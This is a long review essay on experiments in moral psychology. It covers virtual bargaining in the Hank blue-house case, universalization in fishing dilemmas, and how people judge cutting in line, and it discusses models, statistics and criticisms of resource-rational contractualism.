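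Levine and colleagues also asked 24 people to explain in their own words what Hank should do. About three-quarters thought he should accept, and 61% of those brought up paying the neighbor unprompted. Nobody mentioned charity. When asked to imagine being the neighbor, 96% of participants said they would be satisfied with half the money. Yet only 43% thought there was an ethical way for Hank to accept. One participant wrote that accepting wasn't ethical but that the neighbor would make fun of Hank for turning down a million dollars. Levine and colleagues suggest that people associate the word "ethical" with following rules. They may be right, but then people can be confident of an agreement and still hesitate to call the act ethical.

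### Comparing the bargaining model with its rivals

A larger experiment varied the offer and the damage. Each of 360 participants saw one offer: $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1,000,000, or a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. They judged ten acts, from painting the neighbor's mailbox blue to demolishing his house, and said what Hank would owe the neighbor afterwards. Another 100 people estimated the least that a homeowner would accept for each kind of damage. The 2018 and 2024 papers both report this design with the same numbers of participants, so it should count as one result.

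Levine and colleagues compared the predictions of several models.

| Model | What affects whether Hank may accept | What Hank should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Nothing | No prediction |
| Lenient rule | The damage | No prediction |
| Total welfare | The offer and the damage | Any amount |
| Total welfare, if extra money matters less to people who have more | The offer and the damage | About half the offer |
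| Hank's preferences, including some concern for his neighbor | The offer and the damage | Enough to cover the damage |
| Agreement | The offer and the damage | Enough to cover the damage, or half the offer |

Participants found it more acceptable for Hank to go ahead when the offer was larger and less acceptable when the damage was greater. In a regression on the log odds of acceptance, the coefficients were 0.136 for the log offer and −0.212 for the log compensation, both highly significant. The effect of the offer counts against both rule models as accounts of the overall pattern, because both predict that the offer makes no difference.

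In 2018, Levine and colleagues had fitted a more explicit bargaining model, in which the probability of judging the act acceptable was

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × compensation))).

γ determines how sharply judgments change as the deal improves, and β allows for the neighbor wanting something extra for his trouble. Both amounts are in units of utility, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The model uses a compensation figure high enough to satisfy nine out of ten people, on the assumption that participants wanted to be fairly sure the neighbor would agree. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.935.

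The fit is close, but it doesn't show how far the model beat its rivals, because the researchers compared the patterns each model predicted and didn't calculate fit scores for the rivals. A welfare model would use the same two quantities, the offer and the damage, and would probably fit the acceptability judgments about as well. The threat to Hank's son doesn't distinguish the models either. More than 90% of participants accepted at least some damage to save him, but so would someone who adds up welfare, someone whose rule has an exception for emergencies, and a bargainer who expects Hank to pay the neighbor back later.

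The payments are more informative. Many participants chose an even split, whatever the offer and the damage. Others chose amounts that rose with the damage when the offer was $10,000 or more. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, many thought Hank should hand over the whole offer. The agreement model allows for all three responses, but no rival model in the table does.

But the agreement model has the advantage here of allowing more than one reasonable settlement. It also isn't clear that participants worked out anything like the Nash solution. For $1,000,000 and $10,000, that solution is 50.5% of the offer, and Levine and colleagues counted anything from 50% to 55% as an even split, so a person following the simple rule "split it down the middle" would also fall in that range.

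The second welfare model is also closer to bargaining than it looks in the table. If Hank and his neighbor start out equally rich, and extra money matters less to whoever has more, total welfare is highest when they end up equally rich. That requires a payment of (M + d) / 2, the same as the Nash solution. Levine and colleagues predict an even split from this model because most of the damage is small compared with a homeowner's wealth. The models differ more clearly on windfalls that have nothing to do with the neighbor. This welfare model implies Hank should share those too, but people in the 2018 study mostly let him keep the money for painting his own house.

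### Steve, Carol and the charity

Participants might still have been combining a concern for total welfare with a concern for the neighbor. To test this, Levine and colleagues had 163 people (after excluding 46 who failed comprehension questions) read about two homeowners whom Hank had never met. Hank picks Steve's address at random from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. Carol's house has already been painted in an unrelated mix-up that Hank read about in the newspaper. If Hank simply cares about people whose houses end up the wrong color, he should treat Steve and Carol alike.

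| Most morally acceptable choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay Steve only | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and pay both Steve and Carol | About 10% |
| Accept and keep the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and donate the money | 1.8% |
| Accept and pay Carol only | 0% |

The near-absence of donations is strong evidence that people were not trying to do the most good with the money. The difference between Steve and Carol is harder to interpret. On the bargaining account, Hank owes Steve money because he needs Steve's agreement. But someone following the ordinary rule that people should pay for damage they cause would also pay Steve and not Carol. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Hank might instead pay Steve to keep him from getting angry. The last two explanations don't require anyone to imagine a negotiation, but they also don't obviously explain why so many people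 in the earlier experiments thought the neighbor should get half.

### People who always refuse

In the experiment with ten kinds of damage, 59.7% of participants rejected every case they saw. Levine and colleagues fitted the regression again to the remaining 123 participants, leaving out the threat to Hank's son. The effect of the damage became stronger, with a coefficient of −0.359, but the effect of the offer fell by almost half, to 0.073. Each participant saw only one offer, so a likely explanation is that a bigger offer works partly by reducing the number of people who reject every case. If so, some people who seemed to follow the rule strictly would have accepted some cases if the stranger had offered more.

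Some participants might also always refuse because they think exceptions weaken a useful rule, or because they assume the neighbor would be furious whatever Hank paid him. Levine and colleagues suggest telling these participants that the neighbor would be happy with the money. Those who had expected him to be angry should change their minds, while those who think Hank needs permission in advance should not. A later version of the case in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* raises the stakes, which is another way to find out how firmly people hold to the rule.

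### Whose agreement counts

Philosophers disagree about whether an imagined agreement should depend on the personalities of those involved. In Gauthier's theory, the parties know their own preferences and alternatives, while in Rawls's they don't. Levine and colleagues tested which view is closer to ordinary judgment by telling some participants that Hank's neighbor was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if he would end up better off. They told others that the neighbor was very unreasonable and protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if he would end up better off.

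The first attempt, with 145 participants after exclusions, was inconclusive (p = 0.055). In a replication with 582 participants, the effect was much clearer and roughly twice as large. People were more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money when the neighbor was reasonable. They seem to give the unreasonable neighbor a veto, just as the surgeon must take the patient's refusal of blood seriously even if other patients would find it irrational.

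This is good evidence that people care about what the actual neighbor would want. It is weaker evidence for bargaining, because the descriptions told participants almost directly whether the neighbor would agree. Participants could have used that information without thinking about terms, alternatives or what Hank would gain.

The experiments also provide little evidence about larger groups. The people across the street will see the blue house too, and they might have opinions about it. Levine and colleagues suspect that virtual bargaining is practical only when a few people are involved.

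### Decisions with real money

People may be more generous with Hank's imaginary money than with their own. In *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022) reported five experiments with 3,636 participants, built around a new game with real payments. They preregistered all five, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

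Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, in *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*, explain the rules of the game. There are ten lottery tickets, one of which wins. The first player starts with three and the second with two, and the first player decides what happens to the other five. Distributing them requires destroying one of the second player's tickets, which plays the same role as painting the neighbor's house. The first player has four options:

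- **Refuse** leaves the second player's tickets alone, which respects their property.
- **Keep** gives the first player the best chance of winning.
- **Donate** produces the largest expected payoff for the two players combined.
- **Split** gives some of the new tickets to the second player, so that both can come out ahead.

The formula for Hank's payment also applies here. With five tickets to gain and one to lose, the Nash solution gives the second player (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 of the new tickets, so each player ends up with two more tickets than before.

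Many people chose Split or Keep, and far fewer chose Refuse or Donate. When asked which option was most morally acceptable, most participants said Split. Their judgments were therefore more contractualist than their decisions, as one would expect if some of them knew what they ought to do but preferred to win. Prompting people to think in moral terms made their decisions more contractualist. Two control conditions, in which the decision affected the second player less obviously, made them less contractualist. The main results held when the researchers replaced the lottery tickets with tokens worth a fixed amount of money.

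The game separates agreement from the other theories more cleanly than the blue-house story does, because each option corresponds to one theory. However, Le Pargneux and colleagues also treated a split as more contractualist the more tickets the first player gave away. This partly measures generosity, because a first player who gave away all five would gain nothing and have no reason to make the deal.

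In another experiment, with 355 participants, the researchers asked people to imagine that the two players could talk and decide together, and to predict what they would choose. Afterwards, people made more contractualist decisions themselves. This shows that imagining a negotiation can change what people do. It also suggests that many participants don't imagine one, or give it little weight, unless asked.

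The journal version, *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), reports five experiments with 4,103 participants and two tasks. It distinguishes between a tendency to make the choices an agreement would recommend and actual reasoning about agreements. Many participants showed the tendency in the first task. The evidence for the reasoning came from the second task, and the paper describes it more cautiously, as consistent with such reasoning influencing some participants.

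### Do people really simulate a negotiation?

One of the 2026 commentaries holds that moral thinking is contractualist but doesn't simulate bargaining. If so, something else must make people's verdicts match what they would agree to. In the evolutionary theory of André, Debove and colleagues (2022), natural selection produces this match by favoring people who appear to be good partners. Such people have to balance their immediate gain from an interaction against its effect on their reputation. In a simple two-player model, the best balance leads them to follow a general version of the Nash bargaining solution. People could then judge in line with such a bargain without imagining one, just as they can run to where a ball will land without calculating its path.

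Levine and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in their 2024 statement of RRC. They object that evolved intuitions are too rigid for a changing social world, whereas someone who can think through a negotiation can deal with new situations. The blue-house case seems to support them, since our ancestors never faced anything like it. That means people can't have evolved a response specific to the case, but an evolved intuition that takes people's gains and losses as inputs could still handle unfamiliar situations.

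There is little direct evidence for simulation. A few of the 24 people who explained their answers described a later conversation in which Hank would tell the neighbor what happened, and the neighbor would understand. Most of the other results concern people's verdicts. Misyak and Chater said explicitly that their theory predicts which bargains people will reach, and they left the mental process for later work. *How could we make a social robot?* points out that simulating a negotiation also requires some idea of how negotiations work, and that even a simple sale is hard to model when neither side knows what the other is willing to pay or accept. Hank similarly doesn't know how much the neighbor likes his current paint.

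Virtual bargaining is only one of RRC's nine methods, so none of this refutes RRC as a whole. But if people rarely simulate negotiations, RRC loses its main explanation of how they handle a one-off case that no rule or precedent fits.

### Egocentric bargaining

Even people who do imagine a negotiation may do it badly. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that negotiators overestimate how strong their arguments are, how fair their positions are, and how much others will agree with them. People also tend to think they are objective and expect others to see things the same way. Real negotiation doesn't fully correct these mistakes, so imagined negotiation is unlikely to. Mullen and Bauman object that RRC mentions false beliefs about other people but doesn't explain that these beliefs err in a predictable direction.

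Levine and colleagues had already accepted that people can abuse virtual bargaining, as when Hank tells himself that his neighbor never liked that lawn and would welcome some bleach on it. They also accept that people can misjudge others in good faith, and they see the theory's help in diagnosing such errors as a strength. This is a reasonable answer if RRC only describes how people think. But if the errors consistently favor whoever is doing the imagining, virtual bargaining is a biased approximation to real agreement, and that bias should count when comparing it with following a rule. A flat rule against touching other people's property is sometimes wasteful, but it is much harder to bend in one's own favor than a guess about what the owner would accept.

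The blue-house experiments can't show how large this bias is, because the participants were judging Hank and had nothing to gain. The assumption that they wanted to satisfy nine out of ten possible neighbors may describe a cautious observer better than someone who stands to receive the cash. Researchers could measure the bias by paying people to predict accurately the least that a neighbor would accept, and comparing their predictions with what people in the neighbor's position actually accept. Some of the predictors would also profit from the deal and others wouldn't. If people are egocentric, those who profit will guess too low even though they are paid for accuracy. Without such a test, it's unclear whether the gap between judgments and decisions in the lottery game comes from egocentrism or selfishness.

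Mullen and Bauman also argue that RRC pays too little attention to procedure. People often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if they think the process was fair, and having a say is part of what makes it fair. A neighbor who would gladly have taken $505,000 might still resent Hank for deciding without him. Hank could then be right that his neighbor would accept the price and still be wrong to conclude that the neighbor would have no complaint.

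### Telling bargaining from simpler methods

To find out whether people bargain in their heads, researchers need cases in which simpler methods give different answers from bargaining. If the stranger offers $1,000,000, an even split is nearly the same as the Nash solution. The two differ more when the offer is smaller, for example when the stranger offers $10,000 and the neighbor's minimum is either $2,000 or $6,000.

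| Method | Payment if the minimum is $2,000 | Payment if the minimum is $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the damage | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Split the offer evenly | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $6,000 | $8,000 |

When the neighbor's minimum is $6,000, an even split leaves him $1,000 short, so he wouldn't agree to it. Someone who still recommends an even split is probably applying a fairness rule. Each participant would have to judge several cases, because if half the group recommended paying for the damage and half recommended an even split, the averages could resemble neither method.

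Payments of $6,000 and $8,000 wouldn't prove that people had simulated anything, because the rule "cover the damage, then split what's left" gives the same amounts. A further test is to change what Hank could do without this neighbor. If the stranger would be equally happy with another house whose owner has already agreed to a low price, the neighbor is in a weaker position, and a bargainer should expect Hank to pay him less. Someone who checks only whether the neighbor would be satisfied, or whether the split is even, has no reason to change their answer.

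There is some evidence that people respond to such differences. In Le Pargneux's research on bargaining power, experiments with 887 participants examined how to split a fixed sum. People's moral judgments closely followed the parties' bargaining positions when the setting was a negotiation, but the pattern reversed in a closely matched donation. An evolved intuition that is sensitive to the setting could explain this, but a single rule of fairness applied everywhere can't.

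Only evidence about how people reach their judgments can distinguish that kind of intuition from simulation. Researchers could let participants choose which facts to look up before judging Hank. Someone checking for consent needs to know about the neighbor, while someone simulating a negotiation also needs to know about Hank's alternatives. Researchers could also have participants make their judgments while doing a distracting task. If people are working through a negotiation step by step, distraction should hurt their judgments more in cases with complicated terms than in cases like the unconscious patient's, where there is nothing to negotiate.

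## Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Someone who doesn't want to vote in a national election can't use virtual bargaining to work out what millions of other voters would say, but she can ask what would happen if everyone stayed home. People make the same argument against picking flowers in a public park or flushing paper napkins down the toilet at work.

Psychologists call this method universalization. A person estimates how many people want to do something, imagines all of them doing it, and compares the result with a world where nobody does. Without the estimate, the method would imply that becoming a dentist is wrong, because society would collapse if everyone did it. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) therefore ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something. Everyone already feels free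 to become a dentist, and this causes no harm because few people want to.

### Threshold problems

Universalization matters most in threshold problems, where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. Suppose ten people fish in a lake, and a new hook goes on sale that catches more fish. Up to three people can use it without harming the others, and each user gains 1 unit of welfare a day. If four or more use it, the fish die out, and all ten people end up 1 unit a day worse off than they are now. Nobody has used the hook yet, but John would like to.

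If John and one other person want the hook, total welfare would rise by 2 if both used it, so John may use it. If all ten want it, total welfare would fall by 10 if they all used it, so he may not, even if he knows that the other nine never will. Someone who considers only the consequences of John's own act would permit it in both cases, because one more hook always adds 1 unit.

Levine and colleagues express the probability that someone will judge the act acceptable as

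P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

U(n) is total welfare when n people do the act, and nᵢ is the number who would do it if they felt free to. τ determines how strongly the difference in welfare affects judgments, and β makes them stricter or more lenient overall. With τ = 0.2 and β = 0, the probability is 60% when two people want the hook and 12% when ten do. A model that counts only the effect of John's own hook gives 55% in both cases.

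The paper compares universalization with four other ways of judging John.

| Model | What matters | Does it matter how many people want the hook? |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | Total welfare if everyone who wants the hook uses it | Yes, once they exceed what the lake can support |
| Outcome | The effect of one more user | No |
| Pessimistic outcome | The effect of one more user, assuming everyone else who wants the hook will use it | Only when John's hook could tip the lake into collapse |
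| Rule | Whether a rule forbids the hook | No |
| Norm | How many people think using it is wrong | Only if their restraint suggests disapproval |

Other social dilemmas are less useful for telling these models apart. For example, every piece of litter does a little harm, so a person who considers only outcomes would also condemn littering.

### The fishing experiments

In the main experiment, participants read a story in which twenty vacationers are fishing at a lake. A new fishing hook is harmless if fewer than three people use it, but the fish are certain to die out if more than seven do. One vacationer, John, asks each of the others about the hook. In one version, none of them is interested, because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that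 nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it.

After exclusions, about 600 participants remained, some of whom read similar stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. When nobody else was interested, 76% thought John's act was acceptable, compared with 44% when everyone was interested. The rules and John's effect on the lake were the same across the versions.

But the vacationers' restraint might have suggested to participants that there was a norm against the hook. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 250 participants after exclusions, in which the restraint was the same in both versions. All the other vacationers would have been interested in the hook, but they were committed to traditional fishing and knew nothing about any danger to the fish. In one version the fish would die out if more than five people used the hook, while in the other any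 number could use it safely. Participants judged John's act acceptable 51% of the time in the first version and 93% in the second. A norm against the hook can't explain this difference, since the vacationers' attitudes were identical.

A lingering worry that others would copy John is harder to rule out as an explanation. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025), a mathematical model of how behavior spreads, shows that an act keeps spreading if each person who does it inspires more than one other on average. In that situation, asking "what if everybody did that?" is close to asking what will happen. Levine and colleagues excluded participants who didn't accept that the others would refrain, which makes this explanation less likely. But a person can accept a story's premise and still be influenced by how such situations usually turn out.

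Participants might also have objected to free riding, since John can use the hook safely only because the others don't. When the researchers asked a separate group why his act was wrong, 86% found it convincing that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, but 56% also found it convincing that the act was unfair. Resentment alone can't explain the results of the second experiment, because John catches more fish than those who hold back in both versions. But he depends on their restraint only when the fish are in danger, so universalization and an objection to free riding predict the same judgments.

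### Whose welfare counts

Immanuel Kant's own test is whether a person can consistently will that everyone act on the same maxim, the principle behind the act. Many of his followers take it to rule out acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. *When Small Acts Scale* notes that the test constrains maxims rather than predicting behavior. The psychological model, by contrast, depends on how many people actually want to act.

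Levine and colleagues tested whether people care that an action would defeat its own purpose if everyone did it, or care about everyone's welfare. They changed the story so that John runs a tour boat and can earn more by using a new motor oil. The fishermen could profit from the oil too, but if they all used it, it would kill the fish. John would still have his tours, so universal use wouldn't defeat his purpose, and a separate group confirmed that he would be fine. When the fishermen weren't interested in the oil, 71% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use it, but only 42% did when the fishermen were interested. Participants were therefore considering the fishermen's welfare, not just John's.

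### How many people universalize

In the main experiment, acceptance fell by 32 percentage points when everyone wanted the hook, so Levine and colleagues estimate that about 32% of participants were universalizing. They estimate 35% for the second experiment, although the percentages they report for it differ by 42 points.

Another experiment measured this more directly by asking each participant to judge John six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. Of the 350 participants remaining after exclusions, 55% always accepted his act and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, and their acceptance fell mostly at the threshold where the fish would start to die out. When the researchers moved that threshold from between four and seven users to between ten and thirteen, the drop moved with it. A statistical model that included the threshold predicted judgments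 better than one that used only the number of interested people (p = 0.013), which is further evidence against the norm account.

Levine and colleagues then fitted their formula to these 27%. It fit better when they used other participants' estimates of how each number of hooks would affect the lake (an AIC of 609, where lower is better) than when they assumed welfare was flat on either side of a sudden collapse (621). Both versions assume universalization, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the model fits than its rivals. Fitting only the people whose answers varied also favors universalization, since most of the rivals predict constant answers. The evidence against those rivals comes from the drop in acceptance and where it occurs.

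The estimates of 27% to 42% also leave out participants who failed the control questions, between a third and a half of those in the fishing experiments. Excluding them makes sense when the design depends on an unusual premise, but the share of people who universalize in daily life could be higher or lower than these estimates.

People recognize the argument when they see it. Participants in one study (130 after exclusions) judged whether different explanations of why an act was wrong were convincing. For threshold problems, they endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, harm to someone in only 20%, and unfairness in 32%. But they also endorsed the universalization argument in 52% of responses about straightforward harms such as hitting a person, where nobody needs it. Finding the argument convincing is therefore weak evidence that someone used it to reach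 a judgment.

### Children

Lawrence Kohlberg placed universalization at the highest of his six stages of moral development, and thought people reached that stage only after studying formal moral theory. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one story, children walk home on a path made of rocks, and Jimmy wants to take one for his collection. In one version he is the only child who wants a rock, and in the other all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Jimmy is alone when he takes the rock, so nobody will copy him.

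In the first story each child heard, children were more likely to say "Okay" when only one child wanted to act (p = 0.009), and the researchers found no sign that the effect grew with age. The effect was small. Of the children who judged two stories, 79% gave the same answer to both. Of the rest, 26 switched in the direction universalization predicts and 11 switched the other way.

This is some evidence that children can universalize long before they study philosophy. But the experiment didn't include a version where everyone could safely take a rock, so a child might have reasoned only that Jimmy shouldn't take one because all the other children had decided not to. Levine and colleagues also urge caution, because they didn't test the model as fully with children as with adults.

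### Later tests

All the fishing experiments told participants what would happen if various numbers of people used the hook. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, point out that these experiments therefore don't show whether people can imagine those consequences for themselves. They and others have since tested universalization in cases about waiting in line, where participants have to work out what would happen if everyone left the line.

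Economists have studied universalization separately, mostly to explain how people behave. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 and 2016 that evolution can sustain it. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) lists four laboratory studies from 2020 to 2024 that support it. These studies are some independent evidence that universalization affects what people do, but they don't replicate the fishing results.

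### Is universalization a kind of bargaining?

In RRC, universalization counts as imagined bargaining over rules. Awad and colleagues reason that a person who universalizes checks whether someone is claiming a privilege they couldn't grant to everyone. If everyone could have the same freedom without trouble, people would presumably agree to allow it. Levine and colleagues add that a community can make almost any norm stable by enforcing it, so people need a way to predict which norm it would choose.

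But the formula includes no negotiation and simply adds up everyone's welfare, as a rule-utilitarian would. Suppose the hook doesn't endanger the fish, but takes some of the catch away from people who don't use it. Six people want the hook and would gain 3 units each, while the other four would lose 2 each. Total welfare rises by 10, so with the same settings as before, the formula gives an 88% chance that someone will find the hook acceptable. Yet the four who lose would have no reason to agree unless the others compensated them. The tour-boat experiment doesn't settle which standard people use, because universal use of the oil would be bad by either one. In 2020, Levine and colleagues explicitly left open whether people ask which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to.

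Bargainers would also consider more options than universalization does. In the lake that supports three hooks, universalization compares all ten people using the hook with nobody using it, and so forbids it. If the ten could talk, they could share three hooks, each using one for three days out of ten, and all be better off than under a ban. RRC can explain the ban as an approximation that takes little effort but misses this agreement. That explanation has content only if it predicts that people will switch to sharing when it is easy to arrange or when a lot is at stake.

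The formula also leaves out bargaining power. Levine and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why people favor equal rules even when one side has an advantage. Because people are sometimes in the stronger position and sometimes in the weaker one, they might all agree to a rule that treats everyone alike. Levine and colleagues also predict that people use universalization to choose rules, not only to judge single acts, but they say this has not yet been tested.

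Le Pargneux distinguishes "fully-fledged" virtual bargaining, in which someone imagines offers and counteroffers, from a "minimal" kind, in which they imagine only a mutually beneficial result. Universalization could count as the minimal kind if people check that the result benefits everyone. If they check only that the total benefit goes up, it is hard to see what makes universalization contractualist.

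### What counts as doing the same thing

Anyone who universalizes must first decide what "the same" means. If John uses the hook on July 17, the rule might be that everyone may use it, that everyone may use it on July 17, or that everyone named John may use it. The last rule would be harmless at almost any lake. *What if everybody did that?*, an earlier conference abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, referred to everyone who is "similarly situated", but we must still decide which similarities matter.

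One solution is to describe an act by the agent's reasons for it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) takes this approach, and gives the example of an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, even when there is no emergency. If all ambulance drivers did this, other motorists would start to ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer make trips faster. This approach excludes the rule about people named John, because John's name isn't his reason for using the hook.

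However, John may sincerely be following a rule that makes the test too easy to pass, such as "use the hook if fewer than three others are using it". If all ten people at the lake followed this rule, at most three would use the hook at a time and the fish would survive. With rules this specific, universalization permits nearly everything that an ordinary calculation of consequences would.

The psychological model has this problem too, because the researchers choose the description when they count the people who want to use the hook. Their choice affects their estimates of how many people universalize. The 44% who accepted John's act when everyone wanted the hook may not have been universalizing, or they may have universalized the narrower rule. Asking participants which rule they thought John was following would help distinguish between these explanations.

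The model avoids the absurd conclusion about dentists, but only by making right and wrong depend on what other people want. John may use the hook if the other fishermen are content with their catch, but not if they come to want more, even if none of them ever buys a hook. Most participants who changed their answers seem to have accepted this. The model also requires a person to know how many others are tempted to do the same, and a voter can't ask everyone in the country the way John could ask nineteen vacationers.

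## Jumping the queue: judging exceptions by what a rule is for

Someone who knows what a rule is for can often judge an exception without working out what would happen if everyone claimed it. Suppose a swimming pool bans glass. The rule is presumably meant to keep swimmers from cutting their feet on broken bottles, so hardly anyone would object to a swimmer wearing a watch with a glass face.

In RRC, the function of a rule is the specific purpose it serves. People usually learn rules without being told their functions, so they have to infer them. If they know what others want and what their circumstances are, they can predict which rules those others would agree to. Levine and colleagues propose that people infer a rule's function by reasoning in the opposite direction, from the rule to the wants and circumstances that would best explain why anyone agreed to it.

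### Working back from a rule to its purpose

A traveler arrives in a village with two wells. The villagers may take as much water as they like from the nearby well, but only one bucket a week from the distant one. Villagers who are pregnant or sick may take a bucket from the distant well every day. The traveler can infer from these rules that the nearby water is plentiful, that the distant water is scarce and more valuable, and perhaps that it has fewer germs.

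Levine and colleagues describe this reasoning in words, but it has the form of Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence:

P(facts | rule) ∝ P(rule | facts) × P(facts).

The probability of some facts, given the rule, depends on how likely the facts were to begin with and how likely people would be to agree to the rule if those facts were true. Suppose the traveler starts out thinking the distant water is equally likely to be cleaner or merely scarce. There might be a 60% chance that the villagers would agree to exempt the sick and pregnant if the water is cleaner, but only a 10% chance if it is merely scarce, since anyone who needs more water can get it nearby. On learning of the exemption, the traveler should raise the probability that the water is cleaner from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

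The traveler can now judge cases the rule doesn't mention. A villager with a newborn baby could probably take an extra bucket from the distant well, but one who wants to wash a cart could not.

People can use the same reasoning to work out whose wishes a rule protects. In another of Levine and colleagues' examples, a girl is allowed to slurp her soup in front of her disgusted sister, but never in front of her grandmother, who shows no reaction. The girl can infer that her grandmother dislikes the noise, and that in this family her grandmother's wishes count for more than her sister's. She can also work out that her grandmother, but not her sister, could give her permission to slurp. Levine and colleagues present these inferences as predictions that still need testing.

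A coffee shop line exists to distribute waiting and coffee fairly and predictably. The customer with the wrong drink has already waited and still doesn't have what he waited for, while the customer in a hurry wants coffee without the wait. The line's function therefore explains why people treat them differently. It is also easy to apply, because an onlooker only has to compare each customer's wait with what he received, not work out the best arrangement for everyone in the shop.

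But people might instead reject the hurried customer because the line would stop working if everyone in a hurry could skip it. Many customers are in a hurry and anyone can pretend to be, whereas wrong drinks are rare and easy to prove. Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so researchers have asked people about many different reasons for cutting in line.

### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

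Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people wanting to cut in line in one setting, either a deli (12 reasons for cutting), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). They said whether each person could go ahead without waiting. They also rated how cutting would affect the cutter, the whole line, and the people at its front, middle and back, and they rated what would happen if everyone in that situation cut.

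The researchers classified each case by whether the person wanted the main service, such as buying something at the deli, and whether the person had already waited. Five of the deli cases illustrate this.

| Reason for going to the front | Wants the main service | Has already waited |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a soup spoon and needs another | No | Yes |
| Is eating lunch and wants another soda | Yes | Yes |
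| Has diabetes and urgently needs sugar | Yes | No |
| Came to repair the oven and has questions | No | No |
| Wants a sandwich | Yes | No |

Participants disagreed about many cases, and a simple rule such as "you can cut unless you want the main service" didn't explain their judgments. In the deli, they were most willing to let the customer with diabetes cut, even though she wanted to buy something, and least willing to make an exception for the customer who just wanted a sandwich.

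Of all the ratings, the one about everyone in that situation cutting had the strongest correlation with moral judgments. Among people who judged the same case, those who saw a larger benefit to the cutter were no more lenient than those who saw a smaller one. But need seems to matter a great deal when the cases are compared with each other. The most acceptable reason in each setting was an urgent one: diabetes, being about to vomit, and a flight leaving in 20 minutes.

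The researchers' final model also didn't include whether the person had already waited. This isn't evidence against Levine and colleagues' explanation of the coffee-shop cases, because the classification was too coarse to test it. The customer who wants another soda and the one who dropped a spoon both count as having waited, because both waited for lunch. But the soda customer got the lunch he waited for, and he hasn't waited for the soda.

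*When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which uses people's judgments to test language models, describes a version of this study with 403 participants and a fourth setting, a classroom. It distinguishes whether a person wants the main service from whether they have already waited and received the right thing. In one case, a person gets an apple and then finds that it is rotten.

### Representing the judgments in a network

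Awad and colleagues also wanted to represent these judgments in a computer. They started from CP-nets, diagrams of conditional preferences such as "I prefer red wine to white if there is meat". Every variable in a CP-net is something a person has preferences about. But someone judging a line-cutter has no preference about whether the line is at a deli or an airport, and also needs to estimate the effects of cutting before deciding.

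The researchers therefore added two layers and called the result a SEP-net. Scenario variables describe where the line is and why someone wants to cut. Evaluation variables are estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be. Both can influence the preference variable, which is the judgment of whether cutting is acceptable. A direct link from the scenario to the judgment represents quick, rule-like thinking, and a path through the evaluations represents slower thinking about outcomes or agreement.

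The network built from the data has a direct link from location to judgment because participants judged the airport cases differently from those at the deli and the bathroom. But the reasons for cutting in line also differed between settings, so they may explain the difference instead of the location.

In later work, Awad and colleagues used SEP-nets to predict individual answers, and they did slightly better than several standard machine-learning methods. The networks were given each participant's own ratings of the effects. They are useful for prediction, but their accuracy doesn't show that people estimate the effects before judging. Participants gave the same judgments whether they rated the effects before or after, and the researchers take this as a sign that people had already thought about the effects. But the order would also make no difference if people made up their minds first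 and then chose ratings to match.

### Lines that serve no purpose

People who judge cases about delis may only be recalling what happens in delis. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by showing participants videos of an unfamiliar game in which eight characters line up to fill buckets with water. Some maps have a single well that only one character can use at a time, so the characters need a line. Others have a long stream, or enough wells for everyone, so standing in line only slows down the characters at the back.

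In the first experiment, 58 participants (after exclusions) each watched 21 videos in which one character left the line and went straight for the water, and judged whether this was acceptable. The table gives the percentage of judgments that it was.

| Characters who left the line | Map where a line is useful | Map where a line is useless |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 89.1% |
| Three or four | 57.3% | 96.6% |
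| All eight | 72% | 95.4% |

No participant rejected every case, so none of them was simply applying the rule "don't cut in line". The usefulness of the line still affected judgments after the researchers accounted for how much delay the characters caused by leaving.

Participants might have worried that one character leaving would start a stampede. A second experiment, with about 60 participants, ruled this out by telling them that the other characters had committed to their choices before the game began. The group also took the same total time to collect water in every video. Still, only 19.7% of participants found it acceptable to leave the line when it was useful, compared with 72.1% when it was useless. However, more than a quarter objected to leaving even the useless line.

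Universalization can't explain why participants in the first experiment became more lenient as more characters left, because what would happen if everyone left doesn't depend on how many actually do. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a norm may lose some of its force when fewer people follow it, which would fit an agreement to wait only if others wait too. When all eight characters have left, there is also no longer a line to stand in.

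The third experiment included maps where it was unclear whether everyone could leave the line without causing trouble. One group of 47 people judged whether leaving was acceptable, while another group of 54 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.84 across the 13 maps.

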